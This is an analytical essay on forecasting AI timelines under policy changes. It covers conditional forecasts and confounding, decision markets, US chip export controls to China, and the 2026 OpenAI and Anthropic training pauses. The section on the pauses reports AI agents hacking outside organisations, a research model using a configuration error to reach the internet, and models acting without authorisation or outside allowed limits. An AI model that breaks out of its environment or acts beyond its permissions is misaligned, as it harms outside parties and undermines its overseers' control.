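On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Aldred warns against treating the figures as authoritative. Some are hard to reconcile. For example, participants gave only about a 25% chance that more than seven developers would be at the frontier of transformative AI, but a 50% chance that more than ten would be at the frontier in 2030. Different teams may have answered the two questions, or understood "frontier" differently.

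Aldred concludes that anyone worried about self-improving programs could do a lot of good by making API restrictions more likely. This assumes that the restrictions cause the whole drop from 90% to 67%. But by the participants' estimates, five out of every seven worlds with API restrictions also have the ban on open release. If their answers are consistent, the chance of self-improvement in the other two worlds must be about 85% for the average to be 67%. An official who introduced API restrictions without the ban should therefore expect a reduction of about five percentage points, not 23. The 85% is only illustrative, because medians from such small groups need not be consistent. Still, much of one policy's apparent effect can come from another policy that usually accompanies it.

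Participants weren't asked for a date in any of these questions. They thought that compute limits would slow AI progress, but the published results don't show by how much.

### Safeguards against biological attacks

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a larger study in 2025, reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any special assumption and then under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

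The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus. The researchers then added safeguards to the influenza scenario. According to the institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, developers would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and guard against users who try to trick the models. Companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders. These measures lowered the median risk to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase.

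Governments are more likely to require safeguards if AI has already made biological attacks easier. A forecaster told only that safeguards exist might therefore infer that the danger is high, and so understate the benefit of the safeguards. The institute specified what AI could do before it asked about the safeguards, so the experts had less reason to make that inference.

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but tests with the biosecurity group SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' forecast conditional on AI matching the virologists was still usable, because a reader who learned of the test result could replace the 0.3% with 1.5% without another survey.

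### Question pairs and conditional trees

Metaculus also lets users forecast an outcome both with and without a condition, which it calls a conditional pair. Once the condition is resolved, Metaculus annuls the forecasts for the case that didn't happen and scores the others against the outcome. For instance, Metaculus asked 11 forecasters about the chance of an AI treaty between the United States and China, with and without an American ban or forced sale of TikTok. They gave 1% with a ban or sale and 5% without. The condition resolved as "yes", so Metaculus scored only the 1% forecast.

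In two pairs of questions, forecasters estimated how a slowdown would change AI timelines. The pair about Metaculus's compute condition had 12 forecasters, and the pair about its laboratory condition had 15.

| Condition, before 2026 | Milestone | Date if it happens | Date if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States restricts compute | AI that can develop AI software | July 2028 | April 2027 |
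| Three AI laboratories constrain capabilities | AGI | May 2030 | April 2028 |

The gaps are 15 and 25 months. The later dates are forecasts for a world in which somebody slows AI down, which the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown forecasts don't cover. Neither condition occurred, so Metaculus annulled both later forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to identify which conditions are worth asking about. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three skilled generalist forecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change it. These events form a tree in which each one makes the final outcome more or less likely by a stated factor. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews and had eight skilled forecasters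 estimate how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

These answers give each question's value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects to revise the extinction estimate on learning how the question resolves. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. A question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value, while a popular question about compute restrictions scored 0.13%.

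Compute restrictions could have a large effect despite that low score, because the score also depends on how likely they are. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks it would be 5% with a treaty. If the treaty has a 50% chance, learning whether governments signed it moves the estimate by 5 percentage points either way. If the treaty has a 5% chance, the estimate moves by only half a point on average, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn that there is no treaty and hardly change the estimate. The measure suits someone watching events, but an official who could bring the treaty about cares that the risk would be 5% with it, however unlikely the treaty was beforehand.

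McCaslin and colleagues also didn't require that the events in a tree cause what follows. This is reasonable for warning signs, since a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it, but choosing a policy requires knowing what the policy would cause.

### When a treaty is a sign of fast progress

The probability of an outcome given that governments adopt a policy can differ greatly from its probability if somebody imposes the policy regardless of circumstances. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a treaty, advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. A treaty halves both figures. Governments have a 40% chance of signing one if progress is fast, because it alarms them, but only a 5% chance if it is slow. The chance that advanced AI arrives by 2030 is then about 37% given that governments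 sign a treaty, but 25% if somebody imposes one regardless, because governments are more likely to sign when progress is fast.

The table shows what happens in 2,000 such worlds.

| World | Number of worlds | Advanced AI by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, treaty | 400 | 160 |
| Slow, treaty | 50 | 5 |
| Fast, no treaty | 600 | 480 |
| Slow, no treaty | 950 | 190 |

A government that imposed a treaty without knowing which world it was in would cut the chance of advanced AI arriving from 50% to 25%. But advanced AI arrives in 165 of the 450 worlds with a treaty, or 37%, and in 670 of the 1,550 without one, or 43%. Forecasters who understand the situation perfectly should give these percentages as their conditional forecasts, and a reader would wrongly conclude that a treaty hardly matters.

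The forecasts understate the treaty's effect because 89% of the worlds with a treaty are fast, compared with 39% of those without one. The treaty slows AI down, but its existence is also evidence that AI was moving quickly. If governments signed in 60% of fast worlds, the forecasts with and without a treaty would both be 38%. At 70%, AI would arrive more often with a treaty than without one, even though the treaty would still halve the chance of AI's arrival in every world.

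Real forecasts show a similar pattern. On Metaculus, 52 forecasters gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict compute before 2050 if AI matched human intelligence by 2040, and 15% if it didn't. Someone who holds those views and thinks human-level AI by 2040 is as likely as not must put its chance at 67% given restrictions and 45% without them. Fast progress may prompt the restrictions, and some could come after 2040, too late to affect the outcome, so the higher chance given restrictions doesn't imply that restricting compute speeds up AI.

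The error can also go the other way. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 30% chance of American compute restrictions by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't. A catastrophe might also scare off investors and customers, which would slow AI development even without a law. Forecasters would then expect later dates if restrictions were passed, partly because of the catastrophe. So the 15-month gap in the Metaculus pair on compute could be smaller or larger than the effect of the restrictions themselves.

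### The dispute over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy. In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In a decision market, traders bet on the same outcome under each option, and get back the money they bet on options that aren't chosen. For example, a company could compare its expected share price with and without its chief executive to decide whether to keep the executive.

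The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy’s fundamental flaw* (2025) that these markets reveal correlations, not effects. In one example, a board chair is rumoured to hate the chief executive. Dismissing the chief executive might help the company, but traders would expect a lower share price if he were dismissed, because the dismissal would suggest that the rumours are true and that the chair may go on to damage the company to hurt him. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, had made the same general point with an example about a presidential election.

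Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the market flips whichever of two coins has the higher price, and contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Coin A is slightly better, but traders may pay much more for B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the market closes. A trader who pays 90 cents for B gains 10 cents if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the market flips A, and the trader gets the 90 cents back.

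Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right by the close, but described a variant, with random days for the reveal and the close, in which they could stay wrong to the end. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both set-ups distort prices badly and that acting on such prices would be a mistake. But he thinks the distortion occurs only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and somebody uses that information to decide. He had been warning of this "decision selection bias" for years, and his lecture slides, *Conditional Markets*, list it as a problem.

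Hanson advises avoiding that sequence. Decision-makers should announce when they will decide, and people who know what the decision-makers know should be allowed to trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can include waiting as an option at each step. *Decision Selection Bias* also gives an example in which biased prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the board should dismiss. Hanson designed it as a worst case, and such errors were rare when he varied the relationship between the two share prices.

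Dynomight and Hanson largely agree about the mathematics of conditional markets. Dynomight thinks the markets are worth running if people treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to view sceptically. Hanson thinks careful design can make them reliable enough to act on. The two differ mainly on how often decision-makers will know something that traders don't.

That seems likely for an AI treaty. Presidents would see intelligence reports, and AI companies would know what their unreleased systems could do. Negotiations might also last for years without an announced moment of decision. In the example above, Hanson's remedy works if traders know by the time of signing whether the world is fast. They would then price advanced AI by 2030 at 40 cents with a treaty and 80 cents without, the correct comparison for a fast world. But a government that wanted advice in 2026 about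 a treaty for 2028 would have to use prices from before anyone knew whether the world was fast.

### How to ask about the effect

Randomised decisions would remove the bias. Hanson suggests that an official could roll two dice and, on a double one, let a coin toss decide whether to change the policy. Traders would bet on what happens if the dice come up that way. The coin toss is independent of AI progress, so its result wouldn't indicate whether the world is fast or slow, and the estimates in the treaty example would be 25% and 50%. However, the official must sometimes follow the coin against their better judgement. Hanson therefore also proposes a milder version, in which a government randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. This gives good estimates for leaving the policy alone, but estimates for changing it could still be biased.

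Governments are unlikely to decide at random whether to sign an AI treaty, but regulators might randomise smaller decisions, such as which data centres to inspect each month. This could show how inspections affect compliance, which is one thing a forecaster needs to know about a treaty. It wouldn't measure how much the treaty would delay AGI.

Researchers can also ask about the common causes of the policy and the outcome. In the treaty example, they would ask for four probabilities, with and without a treaty in fast and slow worlds. The effect then comes from averaging these with the original odds of each world:

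P(AI by 2030 if imposed) = P(fast) × P(AI by 2030 | treaty, fast) + P(slow) × P(AI by 2030 | treaty, slow)

This gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. The ordinary conditional forecast instead weights the 40% and 10% by 89% and 11%, the probabilities among worlds that have a treaty.

The method fails if the researchers miss an important common cause, such as a catastrophe that prompts a treaty and also scares investors. It also fails if they hold fixed something that the treaty would change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how easily the second mistake could happen. The institute surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about worlds with slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. The scenarios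 suit that question, but they specify what AI can do by 2030, which a treaty signed in 2027 would work by changing. Adding a treaty to the rapid scenario would show whether the treaty made very capable AI safer, but not whether it delayed such AI.

Researchers studying the delay therefore need conditions that are settled before the treaty begins. They could use METR's measured speed-up in AI research on a given date, for example, or whether a serious accident had occurred by then.

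The most direct approach is to describe the intervention. A survey could ask people to suppose that the United States and China start enforcing a particular cap in January 2028, for reasons unrelated to how fast AI is advancing. The survey can then ask for the cap's effect without a complete list of common causes. The question is still somewhat ambiguous, because a treaty that governments sign out of fear may be better enforced than one a president signs to win a trade concession.

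The answer to such a question also can't be checked directly, because governments that sign a treaty will have reasons for doing so, and the question imagines a treaty without them. Researchers have to rely on each forecaster's understanding of how compute, algorithms and enforcement interact, which are the relationships a timeline model represents with equations. Asking the same people both kinds of question would at least show how much of the gap between their conditional forecasts came from what they inferred about the world from the treaty.

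### Treaties that nobody signs

Most of these forecasts will never be scored. In 2026, Metaculus users gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. If that is right, there is a 91% chance that Metaculus will annul any forecast that assumes this agreement. Forecasters therefore have little reason to spend time on such questions, and those who are good at them can't build a track record to show it.

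Even when a treaty happens, only the forecast that assumed it can be scored, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. Forecasters can therefore be accurate about every date they are scored on and still be wrong about the effect of every policy.

Forecasts also go out of date when people don't update them. The 52 forecasters gave American compute restrictions before 2050 a 30% or 15% chance, depending on whether AI matched human intelligence by 2040. The overall probability must lie between those two numbers, but forecasters on a separate Metaculus question later put it at 39.9%. The two groups probably answered at different times, and few people had updated the conditional forecasts.

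Researchers could choose conditions that are more likely to occur. The experts in the institute's 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If experts made one forecast assuming such a restriction and another assuming none, each forecast would have a good chance of being scored. But a government can restrict a release without limiting the developer's training runs, so the results would provide little evidence about a treaty that caps compute.

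The answer to that question also depends heavily on its wording. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, although many people would call it a restriction on safety grounds.

Vague descriptions of treaties cause the same problem. In Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, forecasters gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030. On another question, they gave a 26% chance that the two countries would sign one before 2030. In 2026, users gave a 5% chance of a treaty to limit AGI before 2030, but 9% for an agreement on frontier AI, even though that question had a deadline a year earlier. The forecasters may not disagree about politics, since each question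 describes a different agreement.

Differences in the policy itself are larger still. One of the 2023 workshop's scenarios included a treaty that banned training runs above about 10^28 FLOP. MIRI's draft agreement sets the limit at 10^24. Both would count as a treaty that caps training compute, but the first permits runs 10,000 times as large. If training compute grows 5x a year, developers starting at the lower limit would take almost six years to reach the higher one. A forecaster who pictured the workshop's cap might expect no delay before 2030, while one who pictured MIRI's might expect a ten-year delay, so averaging their answers would produce a delay that neither expects.

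Survey questions can describe a policy as specifically as modellers do in their simulations. For example, a survey could ask forecasters to assume Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on capabilities research, with a stated level of compliance. The forecasts could provide an independent check on the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect.

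## Export controls and pauses: inputs changed by decision

Governments and companies have already changed several inputs on purpose, so forecasters don't have to imagine these changes as they do a treaty. The United States has limited China's access to AI chips since October 2022. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, while the largest cloud companies raised their spending plans. Modellers can compare the size of these changes with the growth rates they usually hold fixed.

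### Chips that two governments had to approve

The American export controls of October 2022 covered the most advanced AI chips. A year later the government extended them to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. President Trump reversed part of this policy in December 2025, when he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is now two generations behind the company's newest chips. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) describes the rule that followed in January. Officials now review each application instead of presuming they will refuse it. Shipments to China can't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and the government collects a 25% tariff.

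Licences led to few deliveries at first. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 272,000 chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts total approvals at nearly 880,000 chips. But in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

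Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips, was also restricting imports. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that in August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s, but most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that a day earlier the United States had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely.

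A forecast of China's chip supply based on the American rule alone would have been badly wrong, because each sale needed the consent of two governments and the seller. The chips in Hong Kong would still have made only a modest difference. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, and Dean's projection for AI 2027 implies a world stock equivalent to about 40 million H100s by late 2026. If China has 12% of that, or 4.8 million, another 600,000 would raise its share to 13.5%. At the 2.25x annual growth Dean projected for the world, China's stock would grow by that much in less than two months anyway.

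### Why China's lag isn't the effect of the controls

The 12% estimate comes from AI 2027. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still thought it was reasonable, though the team had no good sense of how much compute China had.

The share also depends on whether one counts chips in China or chips that Chinese companies use. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on foreign data centres might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. That is 10–14% of the October quarter's data-centre revenue, annualised. Licensed sales to China made up about 2.2% of that quarter's data-centre revenue. If Jefferies is roughly right, Chinese companies may depend much more on American chips abroad than on licensed imports.

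Chinese AI systems are about seven months behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. The effect of export controls is the difference between this lag and the lag that would exist without them, which nobody has observed.

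The length of the lag alone doesn't show how much of it comes from a shortage of chips. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If the leading Chinese developer trains its systems with a fifth as much compute as the leading American one, and has equally good algorithms, it is seven months behind. The lag would be the same if it had a tenth of the compute and algorithms twice as good. It would also be the same with equal compute and algorithms five times worse, in which case a shortage of chips would explain none of it.

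Export controls alone don't determine how much compute Chinese developers have. Companies can keep using chips they bought before a rule took effect. If 30% of a stockpile wears out or becomes obsolete each year, as in GATE, about a third is still useful after three years. Smuggled chips don't appear in licensing data, and a licence doesn't guarantee that officials know who will use the chips. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* reports that The New York Times found no apparent activity at the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix.

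Chinese developers can also get more from their chips by learning from American work. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be 13–14 months if they couldn't follow that work so closely, which implies that what they learn cuts the lag by about half. A forecaster who saw the lag shrink from ten months to seven couldn't conclude that the controls were failing, because developers might have become better at copying.

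The controls leave Chinese companies with less compute now but may have the opposite effect later. They give those companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which brings Chinese chip makers the revenue to improve their products. James reports that domestic chips are already taking over the Chinese market. Beijing restricts imports to encourage the same shift, so better Chinese chips in 2030 wouldn't be the result of American policy alone.

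Export controls may not delay the date in a model that predicts when the first system anywhere will reach a milestone. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the November rule would not reduce the company's total revenue, because it has a backlog of orders for its newest chips. If other customers buy the chips that would have gone to Chinese companies, the world's total compute doesn't fall. American developers might even get more of it and reach the milestone slightly sooner. The controls would then delay only the date when a Chinese developer reaches it, which affects how long American developers could slow down before a Chinese one overtook them.

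### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The training pauses began after AI agents attacked outside organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August, after two incidents in which its models acted without authorisation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

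| Company | What it stopped | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
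| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in late September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

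At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was allowed to do. Shelving a public release costs a company revenue, but it doesn't by itself prevent staff from using the model for research. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

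Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei announced it on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. The company first wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its security isn't good enough by January.

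Outsiders can't check this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its October share prospectus, which is some evidence that it is real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. But even a real delay may coincide with a gap the company would have had between two large runs.

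### Six weeks that cost three days

A pause delays a milestone by its full length only if all progress towards the milestone stops. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the later run with better algorithms than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect.

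Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. In this estimate, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it recurs with each new model. However, Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so the estimate assumes much more than the company has promised.

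Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because losing six weeks could put Anthropic behind OpenAI while hardly changing when the first company reaches a milestone. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause, so a model that tracks the best system in the world would have recorded progress during the pause.

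The companies also kept all their chips during the pauses. A developer that stops a training run can use the chips to serve customers or test its security, then give research a larger share of them when the pause ends. Such a pause would change nothing in a timeline model that takes total compute as its input. To represent the pause, the modeller would need a separate input for the share of compute that goes to training, a share that Whitfill and colleagues hold constant.

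### Decisions to spend more

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined capital spending plans for 2026 by about 14% between January and October. Much of the increase came in the summer, when Fortune reported that Amazon would spend $220 billion and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion.

If capital spending grows 1.7x a year, as it has recently, a 14% increase equals three months of growth. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. These figures measure different things, because a pause stops work immediately, while extra spending mostly pays for chips and buildings that come into use later. But a critic who says that modellers ignore decisions should also count the decisions to go faster, which in 2026 were at least as large as the decisions to stop.

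Investors haven't clearly turned away from AI either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest in history. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the pretraining delay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Share prices elsewhere fell sharply in November, while Nvidia was without its long-time chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Mowshowitz, the fall was large enough that President Trump intervened and had Huang reinstated. Lower share prices make it harder to fund future projects, but they don't cancel the chips and buildings companies have already ordered.

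Governments can stop some data centres from opening. Texas halted grid approvals for them in 2026. Because construction takes long, a halt mostly affects the compute available a year or more later. The effect is smaller if developers build in another state or generate their own electricity. Before reducing the assumed growth rate of compute, a forecaster would have to know how long the halt will last and how many projects can move.

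### How large a slowdown would have to be to see it

The ECI has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a two-week halt to all progress would lower later scores by about 0.6 points. OpenAI's two pauses together would lower them by about one point, or less if research continued or another company held the lead.

Epoch AI occasionally recalculates the index, which alone can move a model's score by up to a point. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch has also estimated the recent trend at both 14 and 15 points a year. Over a year, that one-point difference changes the expected score by more than a two-week stop does.

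More data would help only slowly. Suppose the scores of leading models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of one point, and a new leading model appears every two months. To distinguish a permanent drop of 0.6 points from chance at the usual significance level, an analyst would need about 22 models from before the pause and 22 from after it. Collecting the later 22 would take nearly four years, and the trend would have to stay otherwise unchanged. A lasting slowdown is much easier to detect. If progress fell to half its usual rate, scores would be almost four points below the trend after six months.

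The trend changed in 2026, at least by some measures. In November OpenAI published log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. At the new rate, 25 days bring as much progress as nearly six months did before. The new rate is based on few models, so it could change considerably as OpenAI trains more.

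These figures come from the same year as OpenAI's pauses, but they don't show that the pauses had no effect, because log-perplexity describes the result of pretraining and the August pause stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If that is right, earlier spending decisions have affected the 2026 figures far more than the pauses have.

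Other measures conflict on whether AI progress has accelerated. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, notes that Anthropic's benchmarking shows the company's recent models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. A two-week stop removes only about 4% of a year's progress, which is too small a change for analysts to expect to find when they can't agree on whether progress has sped up.

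The timing of the pauses creates the same problem as the timing of a treaty that governments sign out of alarm. OpenAI stopped training because its agents had become able to break out of their test environments, and agents are more likely to gain that ability when AI is improving quickly. Comparing months or companies with and without pauses would therefore understate how much the pauses slowed progress.

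### The same decision after six months and after four years

The stoppages of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, so treating compute as fixed over a few months still seems to introduce little error. Epoch AI expects the largest data centre to grow from about 950 megawatts to about 1,530 by February 2027, but an accident or a sudden law could stop developers from using that capacity. Making a short-term forecast conditional on whether a pause occurs is therefore more important than improving its equation for spending.

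The effect of a small change in growth rate accumulates over time. Suppose a policy reduces the growth of a country's compute from 2.5x a year to 2x. After six months, its developers have 11% less compute than they would have had, which puts them about six weeks behind. After four years, they have 59% less and are almost a year behind. A forecaster could reasonably ignore the policy in a six-month forecast but not in a four-year one.

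A forecast for 2030 also has to allow for policy changes. The US government relaxed its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November, and the Chinese government blocked many of the sales that the US had allowed. A modeller who uses one growth rate for Chinese compute until 2030 is therefore predicting what both governments will do, even if the rate comes entirely from past data.

Nobody has yet imposed a long slowdown on the leading American developers. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Later that month, several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In November, OpenAI proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, and Amodei asked Congress for binding rules. But at the start of December there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement", according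 to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026). No leading developer has gone through a year or more of restricted compute, so estimates of how that would affect AI timelines still come from models.
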